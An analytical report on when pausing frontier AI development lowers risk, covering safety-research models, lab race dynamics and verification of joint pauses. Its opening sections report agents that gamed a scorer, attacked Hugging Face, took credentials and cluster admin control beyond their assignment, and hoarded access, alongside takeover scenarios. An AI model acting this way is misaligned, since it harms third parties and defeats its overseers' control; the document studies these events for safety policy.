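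About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognized that this went beyond their assignment and continued anyway. The extra check they were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials from Hugging Face, and copied private test data to a public page. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. But the company's security alert came on July 19, about eight days after the attack on Hugging Face peaked.

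### Would more capable agents do the same on a larger scale?

Amodei argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic, so the small amount of damage is not reassuring. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

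Capability is rising quickly, but misalignment may not stay the same. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. But further training can also make misalignment worse. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorized communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model responsible for the incident. It also found that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

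The agents' motives make catastrophe a less obvious outcome. In his summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. According to Pachocki, they also refrained from manipulating people to gain access. They wanted to pass a test, and taking over the internet would be an unusual way to do that. More capable agents might have stopped once they discovered that the scorer made no extra check.

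Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because the group might find them useful. Such access helps with almost any goal. Some projects also outlasted the agents that started them because newer agents took over. An attack could therefore grow well beyond what the original task required, even if no agent intended to cause a disaster.

The economist Tyler Cowen apparently found the mild outcome reassuring. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* replies that a mild cough is no reason to relax about a cancer doctors have already warned you about. The reply is right that small early harm is weak evidence about how bad a growing danger will get. But it assumes that this danger will keep growing faster than people's defenses, which is the point in dispute.

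The incident was probably not just one company's mistake. Anthropic has reported similar but less severe cases, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In the first half of 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing. Cotra, one of the investigators, judged the July incident to be more than halfway to a full AI takeover, as Platformer reports. No agreed scale exists for such a judgment, but it shows how seriously someone who had read the records took them.

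Amodei is probably right that the same behavior would do far more damage if it came from more capable agents. His estimate of 6 to 12 months is much less certain. It depends on whether alignment improves in the meantime, and on whether companies again run such agents with weak safeguards and take more than a week to notice what the agents are doing.

### Can safety research keep up?

The usual reply to these worries is that AI that can speed up research can speed up safety research too. OpenAI makes this argument for building an automated researcher, although it adds that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace. Pachocki points out that some of the most useful safety methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring, came out of general progress in AI. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

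Defenders have the best chance where they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally good model. In its first weeks of use on the world's most important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Patching them then became the slow part, and better AI research does not make every hospital or power company install an update sooner. Fist and colleagues think that fixing weaknesses in advance looks much more difficult in biology than in software, so faster progress could leave defenders there with even less time to prepare.

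A different difficulty with automated safety research is knowing whether the results are right. When Claude agents beat human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, they could score their answers by fixed rules that people had written. Other questions have no such score, for example whether a model would still behave well if it thought no one was watching. An AI could write many papers on a question like that without anyone knowing which were right.

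Cotra described the resulting dilemma on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Checking everything the AIs do slows the work down, but leaving it unchecked may give the AIs the power to take control. METR faced a small version of this problem during its investigation of the July incident. It had so many transcripts to read that it relied on AI models for much of the analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. According to Platformer, METR noticed no specific lies but could not rule out that the model had misled it.

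Safety work also needs enough compute to benefit from the speed-up. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety, Infobae reports. If it raised that to 30 percent, safety researchers would have five times as much compute and everyone else would have about a quarter less. Greenblatt's formula implies that, with the same amount of labor, safety research would go about twice as fast and other research only about 12 percent slower. The formula may not fit safety work that depends on human judgment, but if it is even roughly right, a company could speed up its safety research a lot while slowing its other work only a little.

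## When is a month of delay worth the most?

Extra time makes AI safer only if what researchers learn outweighs the danger of running the current models for longer. How much they learn depends on which models they can study, so a month of delay is worth much more at some stages of AI development than at others.

### The argument from evidence

Safety researchers learn most from models that already behave in the ways they worry about. This is the main reason Amodei supports a slowdown now but thinks one in 2023 would have made little sense. He says the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and that researchers had little to work on with the models of 2023. He calls today's models a "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

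Much of what researchers have learned since 2023 supports him. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to fool an automatic scorer, and nobody could have studied that in 2023 because no model could do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes milder misbehavior in the models of 2024 and 2025, which lied to users and exploited unintended shortcuts to score well on tasks even though developers tried to stop them. Monitoring a model's chain of thought also became much more useful once developers had trained models to reason at length in text.

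But researchers learned more from earlier models than Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests. Developers used them to learn how to use people's ratings to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. Researchers also made progress on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track, but he warned that AI as a whole was ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly. If interpretability was already behind in 2023 and 2024, researchers would have benefited from more time then.

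Lessons from weak models don't always carry over to strong ones, so a month in 2023 was probably worth less than a month now, but it was worth something. Paul Christiano guessed in 2023 that a day with very powerful AI would be worth about two days at the time, and in many cases more. His guess fits this record better than the view that early time was nearly worthless.

Evidence also affects whether people will agree to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as details of the July incident came out. Supporters of a pause in 2023 would have had to rely mostly on arguments about models that did not yet exist. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.

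### The last safe moment may be hard to recognize

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, think it is a mistake to wait for better evidence before stopping, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. A developer that waits for the most informative model may train a dangerous one first.

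An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the dangerous model is equally likely to be any of the next ten, and each new model makes a later pause more useful because researchers have more to study. Let a pause after k models be worth k if the developer has not yet trained the dangerous one, and nothing if it has. The expected value is then

k × (10 − k)/10.

This is 0.9 after one model, 2.5 after five and 0.9 again after nine, so the developer does best to stop halfway. If training the dangerous model causes a catastrophe rather than just wasting the pause, the best time to stop is earlier.

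AI is also harder to control after someone has trained a dangerous model. Until then, inspectors can concentrate on preventing large training runs, but afterwards they also have to control who runs the model and for what, which requires more invasive inspections. Scher and colleagues say this applies equally to a model that can automate much of AI research, because it could find more efficient methods that make up for a limit on hardware. Delay also gives chips more time to spread and governments more time to build secret data centers.

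Recent events suggest that overshooting is a real danger. OpenAI's security alert came days after the attack on Hugging Face had peaked, and Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In both cases, outsiders could examine the warning signs only after developers had built the models.

If the world had stopped frontier AI development in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues published their proposal, researchers would not have the evidence from 2026. They would probably accept that loss. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure, in which case the most useful evidence will arrive too late to use.

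They therefore want a halt that could last for decades, until alignment research has a record of success going back years. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but don't think anyone can be confident it would be enough. They also doubt that AI could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research itself. Early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They disagree with Amodei largely about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones, which nobody can fully test until the stronger ones exist.

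### State hazard and step hazard

Gan separates two kinds of danger to calculate when a pause helps. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

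Suppose that using current models carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month, and that each new model adds a one-time risk of 5 percent. A company that trains three new models in one year faces a total risk of about 24 percent. If it spreads them over two years, the risk from each new model stays the same, but the monthly risk lasts twelve months longer, and the total rises to about 33 percent. In this example, slowing down increases the total risk unless safety research during the extra year lowers the risks enough to offset the extra exposure.

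In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both kinds of danger:

danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S).

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. In the basic version, this knowledge keeps its full value for every later model. If H is the total danger over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent, Gan's figure for takeoff at full speed, corresponds to an H of 1.39.

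### When a pause lowers total risk

During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. A short pause lowers total risk if

m × A > w,

where m is the rate at which a month of research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. The rule assumes that the lab later resumes its old path at its old pace.

Gan sets m at 0.086 for a lab that spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, which means that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months from the Automated Coder, and Gan's equations give these values for a month's pause:

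| Start of the pause | Danger still ahead | Removed by a month of research | Added by a month of waiting | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 removed |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 removed |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | 0.126 added |

Waiting at the start of takeoff adds almost no risk because the model isn't very dangerous yet, and the lab can apply what it learns to the whole of takeoff. A one-month pause at that point lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent. The net benefit of pausing disappears at month 15.9. By month 17, the current model is dangerous to run and there is less danger left to prevent.

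The benefit of a pause also depends on what the lab does with its compute. If it moves the compute from capability research into safety research, safety knowledge grows about 2.2 times as fast, and a pause remains worthwhile until month 16.7. In this case, a full year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If the lab instead uses all its compute to serve customers, safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate, and a pause stops helping at month 14.8.

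### Does better evidence favor a later pause?

The calculations so far assume that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff. Gan also models the case where safety research becomes more productive as AI models improve, as Amodei argues it does. Even if it becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time for a year's pause is still the beginning. This is because capability rises slowly at first and reaches the halfway point only at month 15.1. By then, research is about 1.7 times as productive as at the start, but the models are already dangerous and takeoff is nearly over.

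A later pause is clearly better than an immediate one only if early knowledge also goes out of date. If research becomes three times as productive and half of what researchers know at the start no longer applies at the end, the best time to begin the pause is month 9.2. Compared with not pausing, an immediate pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 45 percentage points, to 30 percent. Waiting until month 9.2 lowers it by three more points, to 27 percent.

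A developer that waits for the best time to pause also needs to recognize it. If a regulator limited the danger to 0.15 a month under the same assumptions, a year-long pause would have to start between months 13.5 and 15.8 to stay within the limit. A developer that pauses earlier learns too little that will still apply to the final models, and one that pauses later has already broken the limit. The window is about ten weeks, slightly less time than METR spent at Anthropic working out how fast the company was advancing.

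These results favor pausing early in takeoff, around the Automated Coder milestone, which most of the AI Futures Project's forecasts put after 2026. They don't contradict Amodei's view of 2023, when m may have been much lower. With a slower takeoff, the best time to pause can come much later. For example, if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, research productivity triples, and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause is month 26.

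### How much safety research a limit requires

Gan asks whether a government can keep two promises at once, to hold danger below a fixed level and to avoid falling too far behind a rival. In the main scenario, the limit on danger is 4.92 percent a month for three frontier companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. No milestone may come more than 12 months late, so takeoff can last at most 30 months.

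Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes about eight months if a lab uses the usual 5 percent of its compute for safety research. If the lab uses all its compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Safety knowledge grows only 2.7 times as fast with all the compute as with 5 percent, because compute has diminishing returns.

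The minimum of 17.2 months fits within 30 months only if safety research is productive enough. If the true productivity is less than 0.57 times the value of m used above, which Gan calls the fitted productivity, the lab cannot keep both promises under any policy. Even above that threshold, the lab may fail because it also needs compute to develop the models.

Gan therefore designs a policy that does both. The lab first spends a year only on safety research. It then follows the original path to stronger models, one year late. Because compute keeps growing, this research takes a smaller share of it than before, and the lab puts the rest into safety. The policy works if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that threshold, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the fitted value, it is 2 percent.

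| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out | Can it guarantee both limits? | Customer services lost over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.57 | No | Not applicable |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13 percent |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1 percent |

The short-term loss is much larger than 13 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, then full service with much better models for the rest of the five years. The 30 months without service are the least realistic part of the policy. A company without customers would lose the revenue and much of the investment that pay for new chips, so its compute would probably not keep growing as Gan assumes.

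If a government knows that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value, it can use a gentler version of the policy. The lab spends the first 7.5 months on safety, then puts 21 percent of its compute into capability research, 40 percent into safety and 39 percent into serving customers. Customers still lose about half the value of two years of services. The probability of catastrophe is again 8 percent because this version is designed to just meet the limit.

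### Nobody has measured safety productivity

Gan takes the main inputs for these percentages, which are not forecasts, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The project's forecasters judged that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. They judged that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors limited how much danger each company could create.

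Gan treats that second judgment as if it described a 12-month pause during which compute doesn't grow, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the risk falls from 75 to 40 percent. The model therefore can't show whether a year of safety research would help that much, because Gan assumes it would. The model is more useful for working out what follows if the assumption is true, and what changes if it isn't.

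If safety research is less productive, keeping danger under a fixed limit causes a much longer delay. A lab that slows down just enough to stay under the limit finishes 25 months late if research is half as productive as the fitted value, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. In the second case, the limit can raise the total probability of catastrophe, by 20 percentage points in one version of the model. The danger each month is lower, but the lab spends so many more months with dangerous AI models that the total danger is higher.

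In the extreme case where safety research teaches nothing useful, a permanent cap on capability research would add to the risk, because models would spend longer at every level of capability. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk slightly, by 4.7 points, because the lab would have more compute afterwards and could pass through the dangerous levels faster. That result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If a rapid advance is more dangerous than the same advance made slowly, catching up after a pause could cancel the benefit.

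The 75 percent is also at the high end. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting figure doesn't change the required productivity if the limit on danger falls in proportion. If the limit stays the same, the lab needs less safety knowledge to meet it.

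Researchers may have no way to measure safety productivity directly, because no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened. They can measure how often a model cheats or deceives people in tests, and whether a new method reduces this. But a method that halves cheating in tests may not halve the chance that the model escapes human control. Researchers can therefore only guess how fast safety learning proceeds and what fraction of it carries over to stronger models, and the value of a month of delay depends heavily on both.

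### Learning from the finished system

Bostrom puts the most valuable time later, after someone has built AGI but before they deploy it widely. His multiphase model assumes that safety research speeds up sharply at that point:

| Stage | Safety progress | Length of the stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AGI exists | Moderate | Until someone builds it |
| Just after someone builds it | Very rapid | Weeks to months |
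| Next | Fast | About a year |
| Later | Moderate again | Several years |
| Long run | Very slow | Indefinite |

Until AGI exists, researchers must work with weaker systems and guess which methods will still apply. Once they have AGI, they can test it in a controlled environment, adjust it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

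In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause begins after AGI exists and lasts months or a few years. In some of them, it is also worth reaching AGI sooner so that the rapid safety progress starts earlier. This second result depends on his moral premises, under which every year of waiting harms people alive today. His assumption about when researchers learn fastest doesn't depend on those premises, but he chose the rates of progress rather than estimating them from data. In the forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

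Bostrom and Gan reach different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about the risk of waiting. In Bostrom's model, the risk from AI comes when someone launches it, so a developer can study a finished AGI without that risk before deploying it. In Gan's model, an AI is dangerous as soon as it exists, and even a one-month pause at the end of a full-speed takeoff would carry more than a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

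The July 2026 incident is evidence that a model can be dangerous before it is deployed. OpenAI was still testing the models when their agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer would need much better containment before it could safely spend months studying a far more capable system. Bostrom's late pause could be very productive if containment worked, but otherwise the developer would need to have done most of the safety work beforehand.

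Bostrom also considers a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its AGI is. Researchers run a new safety test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. A system with an 80 percent risk of catastrophe usually fails. But a system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so a pass does little to distinguish them. The best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after failures. This works better than any fixed launch date, provided the people in charge are willing to wait when a test fails.

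### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Regulators could apply the same idea throughout AI development. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. People learn some things about a technology only by developing or deploying more of it, which is risky because they may not be able to reverse that step. They learn other things as time passes, but waiting delays the technology's benefits.

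In the model, a company decides at each date how far to expand a technology, and a regulator decides what to allow. The company may know more than the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks because it gains more if things go well or bears less of the harm if they go badly. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how much risk the company is willing to take.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may expand by each date. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and it changes as new evidence arrives. The company can go slower than the cap but not faster. If the company goes slower, it has probably found bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for. Since the company is less cautious than the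 regulator, anything that persuades it to wait should persuade the regulator too, so the regulator doesn't need to push the company up to the limit.

Some other rules, including certain taxes, can match this guarantee at the outset. But the regulator may later want to abandon them, and companies can anticipate this. Under the conditions Koh and Sanguanmoo study, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and leaves the regulator no reason to abandon it.

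This weakens the case for searching for a single best month. A regulator could allow more development while people are learning a lot from models at low risk, and tighten the limit when evidence of danger appears, without deciding years in advance when a pause should begin. The result assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's level and enforce the cap, and that there is only one company. The problem that Scher and colleagues raise also remains. If warning signs appear only after a model is already dangerous, a regulator who waits for them will tighten the limit too late.

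Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in June 2026, about a month before the Hugging Face incident. The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that it was right to continue, since a choice with a 10 percent chance of disaster avoids disaster nine times in ten.

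## Does a careful developer help by staying ahead, or by slowing down alone?

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit applies to a single company with a single regulator. A real developer has rivals, who can keep going when it slows down. A company that cares about safety can stay near the front, where it may influence the others but also adds to the pace. Or it can hold back and risk leaving the frontier to less careful developers.

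### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic has chosen to stay near the front. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was meant to lower the risk from everyone's AI as well as its own, through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt. It also tries to attract the best researchers with responsible practices, so that competitors have to match those practices to hire the same people. And it advocates for regulation and publishes detailed risk analyses, which help outsiders oversee the industry.

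Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This differs from an older argument for staying ahead, in which a careful developer tries to build very powerful AI before a careless one does. That plan works only if the careful developer gets there first, with enough of a lead to make its AI safe before anyone else catches up. Amodei says the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI first. But he still applies the older argument to countries, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

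He acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." In a footnote he adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still raise standards, though less effectively.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this concession undermines the case for leading. If a company can raise standards from second or joint first place, it could give up some speed and keep much of its influence. He also argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. The first doesn't make up for the second if even the industry's best practices are inadequate, as he believes they are. He has a smaller doubt about the hiring story, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much its safety practices mattered to them.

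### Have standards spread?

The best recent example of a standard spreading is the use of outside evaluators who work inside a company. Anthropic committed to hosting them in September 2026, and OpenAI later did the same. Amodei says a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has given its evaluators all the access the original promise implied. It's unclear how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI, which also had its own reason to invite outsiders in because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

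Written safety policies are an older example. Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to its models' capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its approach draws on such policies, but credits the idea to METR. METR doesn't build frontier models, so at least some good ideas spread from organizations that aren't leading developers.

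OpenAI was also the first of the two to slow down in 2026. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic announced its own delay in late November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, but their response did not include a matching delay.

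Competition has also pushed a company near the front to lower its own standard. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy promised a pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

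Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up the rest of the field. METR's finding that the company roughly doubled its own pace shows that a safety-minded developer can push the frontier forward quickly, but not how much its rivals sped up in response. The spread of standards is better documented, but most of the examples involve monitoring, testing and disclosure, which a company can adopt without giving up much speed. A company would have to give up much more to copy a long delay.

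### What rivals lose when a leader stops

A company that pauses gives its competitors time to release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours (2026) argues that a pause will set a company back further as AI takes over AI research. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But a competitor that had fully automated its research might do several months' worth of work in that time.

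Rivals can also lose something when a leader stops, because they have fewer new models and methods to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability),

where δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. Copying is fast while the gap is wide, and stops when there is nothing left to copy. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, and G is the gap when the leader stops, the time the follower needs to catch up is

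ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, and the follower has been keeping pace with the leader, so it covers 100 points every six months. With the AI Futures Project's estimate of about 12 months to catch a leader that stops, the formula implies that about 80 percent of the follower's progress came from copying, and gives this path:

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap remaining | Progress in the previous three months |
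| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | |
| 3 | 59 | 41 |
| 6 | 31 | 28 |
| 9 | 12 | 19 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 |

The follower's own research adds only about 10 points every three months, so a six-month lead lasts a year. The same equation makes Amodei's concession more precise by showing that each extra point of lead gives the follower more to copy.

Gan derives the 80 percent figure from the 12-month estimate, so it can't be evidence for that estimate. If catching up still took a year, copying would account for 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

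A leader that pauses loses much more ground to a rival that relies on its own research. A follower that copies nothing, has the same compute as the leader and is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, because its compute keeps growing. By the same equations, a follower three months behind needs only about two and a half months. The three-month gap is closer to the position of the American companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So a company that stops alone probably loses its place to another American company long before China catches up with the United States.

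### Spending a lead on safety

A developer with a lead can use some of it by moving people and compute from capability research to safety research until a rival gets close. Anthropic is doing this on a small scale. UA.News reports that dozens of its engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

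Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic is giving up much less than six weeks of progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of only two or three days for the delay to dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The security improvements could still be very valuable, but the episode is weak evidence of how much a developer would lose from a real stop.

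Gan's model shows how a larger lead might be spent. It uses the same 18-month takeoff and the same assumptions about danger as his earlier work. The leader can stop at the Automated Coder for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. These are the chances of a catastrophe if the follower keeps racing throughout:

| What the leader does | Caused by the leader's AI | Caused by the follower's AI | Total |
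| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races at full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 53% | 18% | 71% |
| Uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly danger from its own models reaches a limit | 49% | 47% | 97% |

(Some totals differ by a point because of rounding.)

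A pause without safety research wastes most of the lead. The limit on monthly danger does worse than racing, even though it reduces the danger from the leader's AI when there is no rival. It slows the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up with a very capable system that was developed less carefully. For a country acting alone, the timing of a slowdown can therefore matter more than its length.

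A leader can also make its lead last longer by protecting its methods. If the follower could copy only half as fast, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the total risk would fall from 29 to 18 percent.

These results assume, like the older argument for winning the race, that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes takeoff, for example because the winner uses its AI to prevent a disaster elsewhere. If the follower instead completes its own takeoff with poor safety practices, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent with the 12-month pause and 99 percent with an all-out race.

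In that case the race to the top becomes much more valuable. If the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, the risk after the leader's pause falls from 94 to 47 percent. The same sharing lowers the risk from an all-out race only to 94 percent, because there is less safety knowledge to share. In this model, a leader therefore does best to guard its capability methods, slow down early and give away its safety research. That may be hard in practice, because some methods, such as training on people's ratings, improve both capability and safety.

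### What the companies promise to do about rivals

Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its promises to delay therefore depend on what competitors do.

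The promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
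| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the first version of these rules left out the most likely case, a close competitor with weaker safeguards. The July version still makes no promise for that case, and Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead as long as it considers itself sufficiently safer than the competitor. He also objects that Anthropic judges its own safety arguments and can rewrite the policy.

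The first promise requires clear evidence about everyone else's unreleased models, which is hard to get. The second no longer binds Anthropic if even one careless competitor has a highly capable model. These conditions matter now if Ajeya Cotra is right that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Amodei didn't rely on any of them when he announced the November delay. He said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, so the company has gone further than its written promises clearly require.

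OpenAI's rule, by contrast, allows it to relax its requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this policy, and 80,000 Hours describes it as cutting corners if someone else does. That summary leaves out the conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its competitor's.

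Those conditions would prevent a secret or careless race to the bottom, but the general standard could still fall gradually, with each company staying slightly safer than its worst rival. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, so the rule may change. When OpenAI described its slowdown that month, it didn't mention any condition about rivals.

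### Why an agreement has a clock

An agreement between the two countries removes the main limit on a pause, which is that the follower eventually overtakes the leader. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. The advantage comes from being able to pause together for longer, which lowers the risk to 6.7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36 months.

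Here too, the low figures hold only if the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other. Otherwise the risk is 94 percent if the leader pauses alone and 79 percent under the 24-month joint pause. A slower takeoff also weakens the result. If full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the risk is 49 percent under the leader's best solo pause and 26 percent under a 24-month joint pause.

A joint pause lasts only if each country can find out that the other is cheating and restart its own program in time. Growing compute makes this harder, because both countries' stocks of chips double every six months while their models stay the same. A secret program that starts at month 24 has 16 times as many chips as one that starts immediately, so its research goes four times as fast. It catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.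 An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would therefore be fast enough when the pause begins but too slow by the end of the first year.

Gan then asks how long both countries would keep paying for inspections. He gives each country a score for every outcome:

| Outcome for a country | Score |
| --- | --- |
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
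| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, and the other country responds by racing. Cheating is then worth

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2.

Cheating is no better than complying, which yields 2.5, if the probability p of being caught is at least 0.32. Inspectors therefore need only about a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat, but they have less and less time to do it. If their time halves, they must search twice as intensively, which costs twice as much. A country will spend at most 1.5 on inspections, the difference between its payoffs from pausing together and racing together.

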